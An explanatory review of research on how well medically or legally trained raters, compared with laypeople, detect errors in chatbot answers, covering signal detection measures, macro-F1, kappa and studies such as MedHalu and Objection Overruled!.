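# Domain expertise of raters and their ability to detect errors in AI answers

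## How a rater catches an error, and how that is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in medicine, law, programming and science. Some of the people who rate these answers are trained in the subject and some are not. Developers use the ratings to train and rank models, and buyers look at the rankings. So it matters how many wrong answers a rater notices, and how much professional training adds to that number. Most of the research comes from medicine, and its findings about doctors may or may not hold for lawyers and programmers.

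Take some advice about diet in pancreatic cancer. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, reporters at the Guardian ran health searches on Google and showed the machine-written summaries above the results to charities and medical experts. One summary advised patients with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that a patient who followed it might end up too unwell for treatment. (Google disputed the findings. It said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources.)

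A layperson has little reason to question that sentence. Nothing in the summary's grammar or tone signals an error, low-fat eating sounds healthy in general, and many people half remember that the pancreas has something to do with digesting fat. A doctor who treats the disease notices the word "avoid" immediately, knowing that these patients digest and absorb food badly, lose weight and need the calories. The remedy for trouble with fat is a bigger dose of replacement enzymes. Dorothy House's *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026) notes that patients commonly ask whether they should go on a low-fat diet, and answers "NO". Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* likewise says that no foods are off limits and that patients who have lost weight should cook with butter and drink full-fat milk.

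### Three ways an error comes to light

The doctor catches that error because it contradicts something the doctor knows. A rater can also notice that an answer contradicts itself or doesn't address the question, or check it against something else, such as a reference work, a calculation or a test run of a program.

For *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,077 health questions with answers and had GPT-3.5 write a plausible but wrong answer for about three quarters of them. One of these answers blames pneumonia on cold air and dairy products. It is internally consistent, so only a reader who knows what causes pneumonia has grounds to object. Another names fresh fruit and vegetables as the foods behind most allergies, then recommends a diet of fresh fruit. A careful reader can catch that contradiction without knowing anything about allergies. A third question asks what damage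 hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum, and the answer is only that hydrogen peroxide can damage you.

Only the pneumonia answer directly requires expertise. Expertise still helps with the other ways of catching an error, because a trained reader can tell which claims look doubtful and knows where to check them. When Agarwal and colleagues asked their medical experts how they had spotted errors, the experts said they used their own knowledge along with UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, two clinical reference works, and public sites such as the NHS's. A layperson can also check the NHS site, but has to suspect an error first.

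People without special training rely less on wrong answers when they have something to judge them by, such as sources or an explanation that contradicts itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 participants difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers controlled whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made participants rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and somewhat more on right ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this result rests on little material, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. The other nine contained no contradiction for an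 attentive reader to notice.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because a missing warning contradicts nothing on the page, so the rater has to know what belongs there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

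### Who counts as an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, defines an expert in a field as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. Both matter for judging AI answers, because a chatbot's mistake usually appears in a sentence nobody has seen before, so the rater faces a new question.

Researchers can't easily measure how much a rater knows about a subject, so they go by credentials. In most of these studies, an expert rater has professional training in the subject of the answer. A lay rater has none, however well educated otherwise, so a physicist reading legal advice is a lay rater. The label "expert" covers a wide range of training. The thirty medical experts whom Agarwal and colleagues hired through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, had to hold at least an undergraduate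 degree in health or medicine, and fourteen of them had no higher qualification. Presumably, few of them would spot wrong advice about dietary fat as readily as a pancreatic specialist would. Whether a study's experts were students, generalists or specialists is often more informative than the label itself.

Goldman was mainly interested in how a novice can choose between experts without being able to follow the subject. The novice can look at how well each side argues, whether other experts agree, and each side's credentials, interests and track record. A single chatbot answer offers mainly the first of these, and language models argue fluently whether or not they are right.

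### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

To measure how well a rater catches errors, researchers need a ground truth, a standard to check each answer against, such as an exam key, a test suite for a program, a formal proof, or the verdict of a panel. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a study of doctors reading scans of a salivary gland, uses the pathologist's examination of the tissue. Where no such standard exists, researchers often plant errors, as Agarwal and colleagues did. This tells researchers where the errors are, but a planted mistake may not look much like one a model makes unprompted.

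The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the rater flags as wrong. Neither means much alone, since a rater who flags every answer as wrong has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, combines the two. Suppose that each answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The rater objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026)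 gives them are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F)).$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to call an answer wrong.

A hypothetical expert who flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. A layperson who flags 60% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones has a d′ of about 0.51. The expert and the layperson both have a criterion of zero, so they differ only in skill. Someone guessing at random has a d′ of 0.

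A rater's criterion can change while their skill stays the same. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains this with family doctors deciding whom to send for cancer tests: raising the criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, and lowering it raises both. If the imaginary expert raised their criterion and flagged only 5% of correct answers, the same d′ of 1.68 would give a hit rate of about 52%. The expert would then miss almost half of the errors without having lost any knowledge. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object to studies of attention that track only the share of targets people detect, because hits fall both when sensitivity declines and when people only become more reluctant to respond, while false alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second.

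Real figures can mislead in the same way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos, and some of that output contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors, compared with the imaginary layperson's 60%, but they were cautious and objected to only 10% of the correct output, so their d′ is about 1.1, twice the layperson's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, explains its measures using a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1, higher than the imaginary expert's, but an overseer with them would reject more than half of the sound recommendations.

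A rater can also score a hit by luck. A reader who rejected the pancreatic diet advice because it failed to forbid sugar would score a hit, although Pancreatic Cancer UK's page says that sugar is usually fine. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore records separately whether an objection names the actual fault, which it calls a "right-reason hit". *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises experiments on overseeing AI because most check whether the judge reached the right yes-or-no verdict, and few check whether the judge found the real problem. Someone who gets the verdict right for a bad reason may get the next one wrong. To make the stricter test possible, *FindTheFlaws* provides five sets of questions, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with solutions in which experts either confirmed the reasoning or marked the specific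 error.

### What happens when wrong answers become rare

Hit and false-alarm rates describe the rater, but anyone who has to act on the rater's flags wants to know what share of the flags point to a real error. That share also depends on how common errors are in the answers.

If the imaginary expert checks 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, the expert flags 8 of the wrong answers and, at a 20% false-alarm rate, 18 of the 90 correct ones. So about 31% of the expert's flags (8 of 26) are right. The layperson flags 6 wrong answers and 36 correct ones, so about 14% of the layperson's flags are right. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, the expert catches 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 answers but raises 198 false alarms, and the share of flags that are right drops to about 4%.

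| Wrong answers per 100 | Expert's flags that are right | Layperson's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 31% | 14% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.5% |

Laboratory tests are often near the top of this table, with half or more of the items wrong. Chatbots in use are probably lower. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), written for the Irish Times, describes a test in which a fifth of the medical answers from five well-known chatbots were "highly problematic". At that rate, half of the expert's flags would be right. As models make fewer errors, a smaller share of flags from an equally skilled rater will be right, and greater skill only partly offsets this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an alarm system for faulty products with a d′ of 2.6, whose alarms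 were right 90% of the time when half the products were faulty. With 1 faulty product in 100, they would be right about 8% of the time.

(The answers that the expert lets through do become safer. With 10 wrong in 100, about 2.7% of the unflagged answers are wrong, and with 1 in 100 about 0.25%.)

The arithmetic assumes that the rater behaves the same way however rare errors are, but people don't. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a baggage scan or a tumour. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, while their d′ hardly changed. In some of the earlier experiments the paper cites, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30 or 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers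 showed the effect about as much as novices did. The pooled estimate may be too large, since smaller studies reported bigger shifts, and searching an image is different from reading medical advice. The shift was also stronger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people rating chatbot answers probably seldom get such feedback. Still, if something similar happens with text, the imaginary expert would drift towards the choosier version with 52% hits and 5% false alarms. If 1 answer in 100 were wrong, about 9% of that expert's flags would be right instead of 4%, but the expert would miss nearly half of the errors.

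The errors that remain may also be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports on people checking matches proposed by face recognition software. At stricter settings the software made fewer false matches, but at the strictest one the share that reviewers caught fell by more than half. That makes sense, because two strangers who get past a strict setting look very alike. A language model's last remaining mistakes could well be its most plausible ones, though face matching is only an analogy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes, argue that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable, since nearly all of the effort goes into confirming that its output is correct.

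### Macro-F1

Many studies of AI errors publish neither d′ nor the two rates behind it. They publish macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that comes from machine learning. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the wrong answers and one for the correct answers. F1 for the wrong answers combines the share of the rater's flags that were right with the share of wrong answers that the rater flagged. It is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either share is low. F1 for the correct answers is calculated the same way, using the answers the rater passed instead of the flags. *MedHal* (2025), a dataset for testing models on medical errors, describes macro-F1 as the average over the "hallucinated" and "non-hallucinated" classes, where a hallucination is a plausible falsehood from a model.

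Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and wrong answers, so a rater can't score well by giving every answer the same verdict. A rater who called every answer in the *MedHalu* collection wrong would be right 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of about 0.43, because the score for the correct answers would be zero.

The drawback is that macro-F1 depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong. The imaginary expert with 80% hits and 20% false alarms scores 0.80 when half of the answers are wrong, 0.66 when a tenth are and 0.48 when one in a hundred is. Macro-F1 scores from two studies with different proportions of wrong answers are therefore weak evidence of which raters were better.

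Experts' and laypeople's scores can be compared fairly within one study, and sometimes the other published figures let a reader work out how often each group flagged wrong and correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues report an overall macro-F1 of 0.70 for medical experts and 0.57 for laypeople. On the largest group of questions, experts gave the right verdict 81% of the time and laypeople 67%. Together with the published recall figures and the share of wrong answers in the collection, those accuracies imply that experts flagged roughly 78% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, while laypeople flagged roughly 59% and 9%. These figures are rounded, and the calculation assumes that the sample people saw had the same mix as the whole collection. So on these questions nearly all of the experts' advantage came from noticing more errors, as the pancreatic example would suggest.

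### Why a preference score measures something else

Much of the feedback that developers collect doesn't record whether an answer was correct. A person picks the better of two answers or gives a thumbs-up. Nobody can calculate a hit rate from such data, because it doesn't identify the wrong answers. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the rater still picks one. And a patient who found the low-fat advice clear and kindly worded would have been satisfied with it.

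Preferences also respond to things that have little to do with truth. In an experiment led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers (UC Irvine, 2025), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers to exam-style questions were to be correct. They consistently overestimated, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots probably give long explanations by default because developers fine-tune them on human preferences, and people prefer wordier answers. Agreement between raters doesn't fix this, since raters can share the same mistake.

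A preference does measure detection in one arrangement, where exactly one answer in each pair is correct and the rater has to say which. The share of right choices then follows from d′. Under the standard assumptions, the imaginary expert would pick the correct answer about 88% of the time and the layperson about 64%. Without a ground truth for each pair, a model may win 64% of its comparisons because its facts are better or just because its paragraphs are longer.

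## Medicine: doctors and laypeople looking for errors in health answers

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of medically trained people and laypeople looking for errors in health answers. In the final version of their paper *MedHalu*, published at the 2026 ICWSM conference on web and social media, 30 experts and 30 laypeople rated 500 question-and-answer pairs. Three experts and three laypeople judged each pair, deciding whether the answer contained an error and marking the faulty words if it did. Each rater had two hours for 50 pairs, or about 2.4 minutes per pair.

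The questions came from three datasets. HealthQA contains short, clearly worded questions from a health website, such as "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?" MedicationQA has short consumer questions about drugs. LiveQA has questions, averaging 42 words, that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. In one, an airport worker worried about spreading shingles asks when it is safe to go back to work.

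| Questions | Rater | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | Experts | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Always "wrong" | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| LiveQA | Experts | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Laypeople | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| | Always "wrong" | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| MedicationQA | Experts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | Laypeople | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
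| | Always "wrong" | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The "always wrong" rows are for a rater who rejects every answer without reading it. This rater is right about 74% of the time overall. The experts clearly beat that accuracy only on HealthQA, and the laypeople didn't beat it anywhere.

Balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro-recall, is a fairer measure. It averages the hit rate and the share of correct answers that the rater passes, so a rater who rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0.50. The experts lead by 9 points on HealthQA, 12 on MedicationQA and only 4 on LiveQA, where they score barely above 0.50. Perhaps that is because LiveQA's questions are long and vague. One kind of planted error is an answer that strays from the question, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer strays from a vague question.

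(The raters' sample may not have had the same mix as the whole collection. The experts' average precision on MedicationQA, 0.78, is hard to square with 74% wrong answers and fits a sample closer to half and half. If so, always answering "wrong" would have scored less than 74% there. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix.)

### The kappa of 0.83

The same paper reports a figure that looks much better for the experts, whose verdicts matched the planted labels with an average kappa of 0.83. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as almost perfect agreement and use it to show that GPT-3.5 inserted the errors they had asked for.

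Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If 74% of the answers are wrong and a rater flags 74% of all answers as wrong, the rater would match the labels about 62% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.83 would then require matching them about 93% of the time. But the detection scores imply that experts were right 81%, 59% and 73% of the time. The same scores give kappas of roughly 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4.

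Pooling the experts' verdicts might explain part of the gap. If the kappa describes the majority verdict of three experts, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters who are each right 81% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. But on the other two sources, the majority would be right only about 63% and 82% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the kappa of 0.83 comes from the final, larger study and the detection scores from an earlier, smaller one. Agarwal and colleagues' first preprint, from 2024, described a study with 100 pairs, six experts, six laypeople and a kappa of 0.73. Its detection scores are identical to those in the final paper, which is unlikely to happen by chance with five times as many raters and answers. The final paper's ethics statement also still mentions six medical experts. But this would not fully explain the mismatch,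 because 0.73 is also higher than the detection scores imply.

If the detection scores come from the small study, they are much less reliable than one would expect from 30 experts and 30 laypeople. LiveQA makes up about an eighth of the collection, so it would have supplied only about 12 of the 100 answers, and each rater would have seen about six of them. The experts' lead on LiveQA would be about half an answer per rater. The HealthQA gap is wider and would be based on about 55 answers, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

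### What kind of errors these were

The first section suggested that expertise matters most when an answer states a falsehood without contradicting itself. *MedHalu* could have tested this because it labels each planted error by type, but it breaks down results by type only for language models. On HealthQA, GPT-4 was right on 73% of answers that contradicted themselves, 67% of those with false facts and 63% of those that missed the question. Laypeople may show the same pattern more strongly, but this is a guess.

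The errors also come from an older model, GPT-3.5, which was asked to write them and given an example, an answer telling new mothers to wait at least 24 hours before feeding their baby. Many parents would catch that. Newer models make different mistakes when they aren't asked to make any. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for poisoned patients, GPT-5.1 made an average of 2.31 errors per record, of which 1.45 were omissions. Invented facts were rare, at 0.24 per record, about the same as in records that physicians wrote. A collection of plain falsehoods therefore tests raters on errors that current models may rarely make, at least in this kind of writing.

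*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a more modern set of planted errors, in which newer models inserted eleven kinds of error, besides omissions, into answers by OpenAI's o3. But the graders in its fact-checking experiment were also language models, so the paper doesn't provide a newer comparison of experts and laypeople.

### Readers who aren't looking for errors

Agarwal and colleagues told their raters to look for errors, but patients who ask a chatbot about a cough usually just read the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closer to that situation in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. They used text-davinci-2, a version older than the model behind the first ChatGPT.

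Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of its verdicts were "maybe" or "no", as 44% did. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. Each participant read ten questions with answers, drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

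One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that it wouldn't, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain between the ribs. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer probably sounds careful to a layperson, but a doctor would see that it leaves open an option that makes no sense for this problem.

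In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers.

| Answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' answers on all three measures, and participants were about as willing to follow their advice. But laypeople did notice some difference in quality. If "not valid" counts as a flag, they flagged 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, nearly the same as the imaginary layperson in the previous section. They caught far fewer wrong answers than the imaginary layperson, 13% compared with 60%, because their threshold for objecting was much higher.

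In *MedHalu*, laypeople flagged roughly 59% of the wrong answers on HealthQA. The errors were more blatant, which must account for some of the difference, but the raters also had a video tutorial, a list of error types and instructions to look for errors. Those instructions probably matter a good deal.

The doctors' answers in this study were also easy for an AI to match, because they were hurried HealthTap replies full of typos. In one about taping fingers, the doctor warned that a tight ring of tape would need to be cut off "when circulaiton is compromised". Participants found the AI answers easier to understand whether or not those answers were accurate, so the low ratings of the doctors' answers may partly reflect poor writing.

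The physicians' ratings cast some doubt on the ground truth. Six additional physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three of the original four physicians, who knew the source of each answer, rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' on all three measures. The two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing the source changed anyone's ratings. Still, the four physicians who sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy all knew that an AI had written them. Some of the 66 answers in the low group may have been sound but marked down out of suspicion of AI, and laypeople who accepted those made no mistake.

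(In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the researchers write that experts too found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers. The blind ratings show a tie.)

Raters can sometimes tell which answers came from an AI even when the source is hidden. Laypeople in the first experiment could not. They guessed the author correctly about half the time, which is chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The answers in that study were all about 40 to 47 words long on average. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers, and even beginners recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study on cancer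 radiotherapy, physicians correctly identified the source of 72% of the AI's answers and 78% of the clinicians' answers. Experts who dislike AI may therefore often be able to mark its answers down even in a blinded study.

### Newer models, and fewer errors to find

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the newest models available to them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors, and collected one short answer to each from every model. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The laypeople were about 25 on average and had or were working towards a degree.

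All ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

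Physicians rated GPT-5 clearly more accurate than the other two models and saw little difference between those two. Laypeople trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay ratings differed little between models, but this holds only for trust. Laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on whether an answer gave clear steps to take, and in the opposite order on how easy it was to read. They could therefore tell the answers apart, but they seem to have missed the difference in accuracy.

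The same is true of individual answers, except for Gemini's. Laypeople tended to trust the Gemini answers that physicians found accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but their trust in GPT-5's and Claude's answers was almost unrelated to physicians' accuracy ratings (0.03 and 0.12). Laypeople also found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate. With only 30 answers per model, any of these correlations could easily be different in another sample.

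This study can't provide a hit rate. Nobody planted errors, and the physicians' opinions were the only standard. The physicians could also flag invented facts, and they did so once in 450 ratings. Either the models hardly ever made facts up or the physicians missed it when they did, and the study can't distinguish the two. (How far such physician panels agree with each other is a later section's subject. Here the agreement was moderate.)

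Other small studies had similar results. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors scored the chatbots' answers higher for accuracy than for any other quality, while the children's relatives scored every quality about the same. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, seven physicians clearly distinguished between four chatbots and largely agreed on their ranking. They noticed that one of them, ERNIE Bot, gave firm step-by-step instructions but was often inaccurate where safety was at stake. The laypeople in Afolabi's study rewarded clear steps, so lay ratings could favor answers like these despite their errors.

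Experts and laypeople can also apply different standards. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study by Zada and colleagues in which expert and non-expert evaluators agreed on only 34% of 94 ChatGPT answers to people describing their symptoms. That is less than the roughly 50% agreement expected from two people tossing coins, which suggests that one group accepted many answers the other rejected.

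The number of errors in health answers depends heavily on the questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers studies in which clinicians generally found no major harmful errors. Researchers who wrote their questions to push five chatbots towards misinformation got poor answers about half the time, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

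### When the user also has to ask the question

All the studies so far gave people a finished answer to judge. Real users also write the question, and what they leave out affects the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, so this affects many people.

Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public assessed medical scenarios. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, doctors wrote the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. Some used a chatbot, and a control group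 used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

Working alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, according to figures from the trial quoted in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). About 45% of these users chose the right course of action. Neither of their results was better than the control group's.

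The Oxford team found that users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot and that small changes in wording produced very different replies. Many replies also mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Only this last problem is about detecting errors, and the trial doesn't show how much each problem contributed. Because every participant was a member of the public, it also doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same chatbot.

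Laypeople find it especially hard to notice when an answer fails to ask a necessary question. Hua and colleagues wrote a case in which a patient says they are throwing up and wonders about food poisoning. The patient does not mention that they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, so they may have ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the case was tried on three commercial models in July 2026, all three replied with home care and a list of warning signs, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. A layperson who checked every sentence of such a reply might find nothing false, since advice to eat bland food is reasonable for ordinary food poisoning, but a doctor would want to know about the diabetes first.

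*CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. A patient who gets such advice has to disagree with it to be safe, and has little evidence that it's wrong except feeling ill.

### How large the expert advantage is

On HealthQA, where the experts did best, they caught roughly 78% of errors and laypeople caught roughly 59%. The experts therefore missed about half as many errors, with no real increase in false alarms. This is the firmest estimate here, but it may rest on a dozen people and an obsolete model.

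Radiology offers a check on it, though the texts there are scan reports rather than chatbot answers. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, junior radiologists found 80% of the errors and senior radiologists 78%. Doctors from other specialties found 66% and people who weren't doctors 38%. Most of the advantage came from having medical training at all, and a smaller part from training in the right specialty. Extra years in the specialty added nothing measurable. (DeepSeek-R1 found 83%, about level with the radiologists, while GPT-4 did no better than laypeople in *MedHalu*.)

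Specialists still miss many errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of 335 confirmed errors. Naming the type of an error is harder than noticing it. But the spread among the three radiologists is as wide as the gap between experts and laypeople in *MedHalu*, so the choice of expert can matter as much as whether an expert checks at all.

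Experts' advantage over laypeople seems to be largest when an answer makes a definite claim about a clear question and the rater has a couple of minutes and can look things up. It shrinks on vague questions like LiveQA's. None of these studies compared experts and laypeople on omissions. Experts should have a larger advantage there, since laypeople don't know what is missing, but physicians in Biro's study caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, which suggests that both groups would do badly.

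Nearly all of these raters were also judging an answer, not asking for help with their own decisions, which probably makes experts look better at catching errors than they would be at work. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who took advice from an AI resisted wrong recommendations 92% of the time when the advice came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one.

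## Law: judging legal advice and checking citations

A homeowner putting up a metal fence asked what the law says after the council refused permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o answered that provisions including section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 let councils enforce such conditions, and advised the homeowner to comply. A planning lawyer who got the same question replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its colour or material. Stricter rules may apply to listed buildings and to houses in conservation areas or national parks.

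Both answers come from *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), a study of how laypeople in the UK judge legal advice. GPT-4o's answer looks well sourced to a layperson because the Act and section it cites are real. A planning lawyer would know section 106 as the basis for agreements with developers, often about affordable housing, and would question its relevance to a fence.

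### What makes a legal answer wrong

Landlord and tenant law differs between Texas and Bangladesh, so an answer can state a real rule and still be wrong because the rule belongs to another jurisdiction. A layperson can notice this if the answer names a foreign court or statute, but an answer that just says "your landlord must give you notice" offers no such clue. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) identifies a particular risk for Bangladesh, because models learn mostly from English-language legal texts and foreign precedents may not apply there.

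A rule can also be out of date. In another of Schneiders and colleagues' questions, a landlord who had said a dog was fine now points to a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o wrote that the landlord's spoken consent could change the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. The property lawyer warned that if the lease says changes must be in writing, the UK Supreme Court's ruling in Rock Advertising makes that requirement binding. That 2018 ruling reversed the Court of Appeal, so an answer that was right in 2017 could be wrong now, and the tenant couldn't tell from its wording.

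Laypeople have trouble noticing when an answer misapplies a correct rule, because they would need to understand how the rule works. But they know the facts of their own case and can notice when an answer relies on something that never happened.

Even a lawyer can't identify an invented case just by reading carefully, because no lawyer knows every case. A specialist might get suspicious of a perfect precedent they have never heard of. But anyone can search for the case, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking AI's legal work. A layperson who searches can catch this error about as well as a lawyer can.

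### Laypeople who would rather act on the AI's advice

Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in total. They prepared 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum for legal advice. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the ones in their own specialty. The lawyers were unpaid, and one was an author of the paper. In the first two experiments, every participant read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

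| | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice, while those who did know showed no significant preference. The effect is modest, half a point in one experiment and a quarter of a point in the other. The high scores overall are at least as striking, because they mean participants were fairly willing to act on almost any advice, much like the laypeople who accepted most of GPT-3's low-accuracy medical answers.

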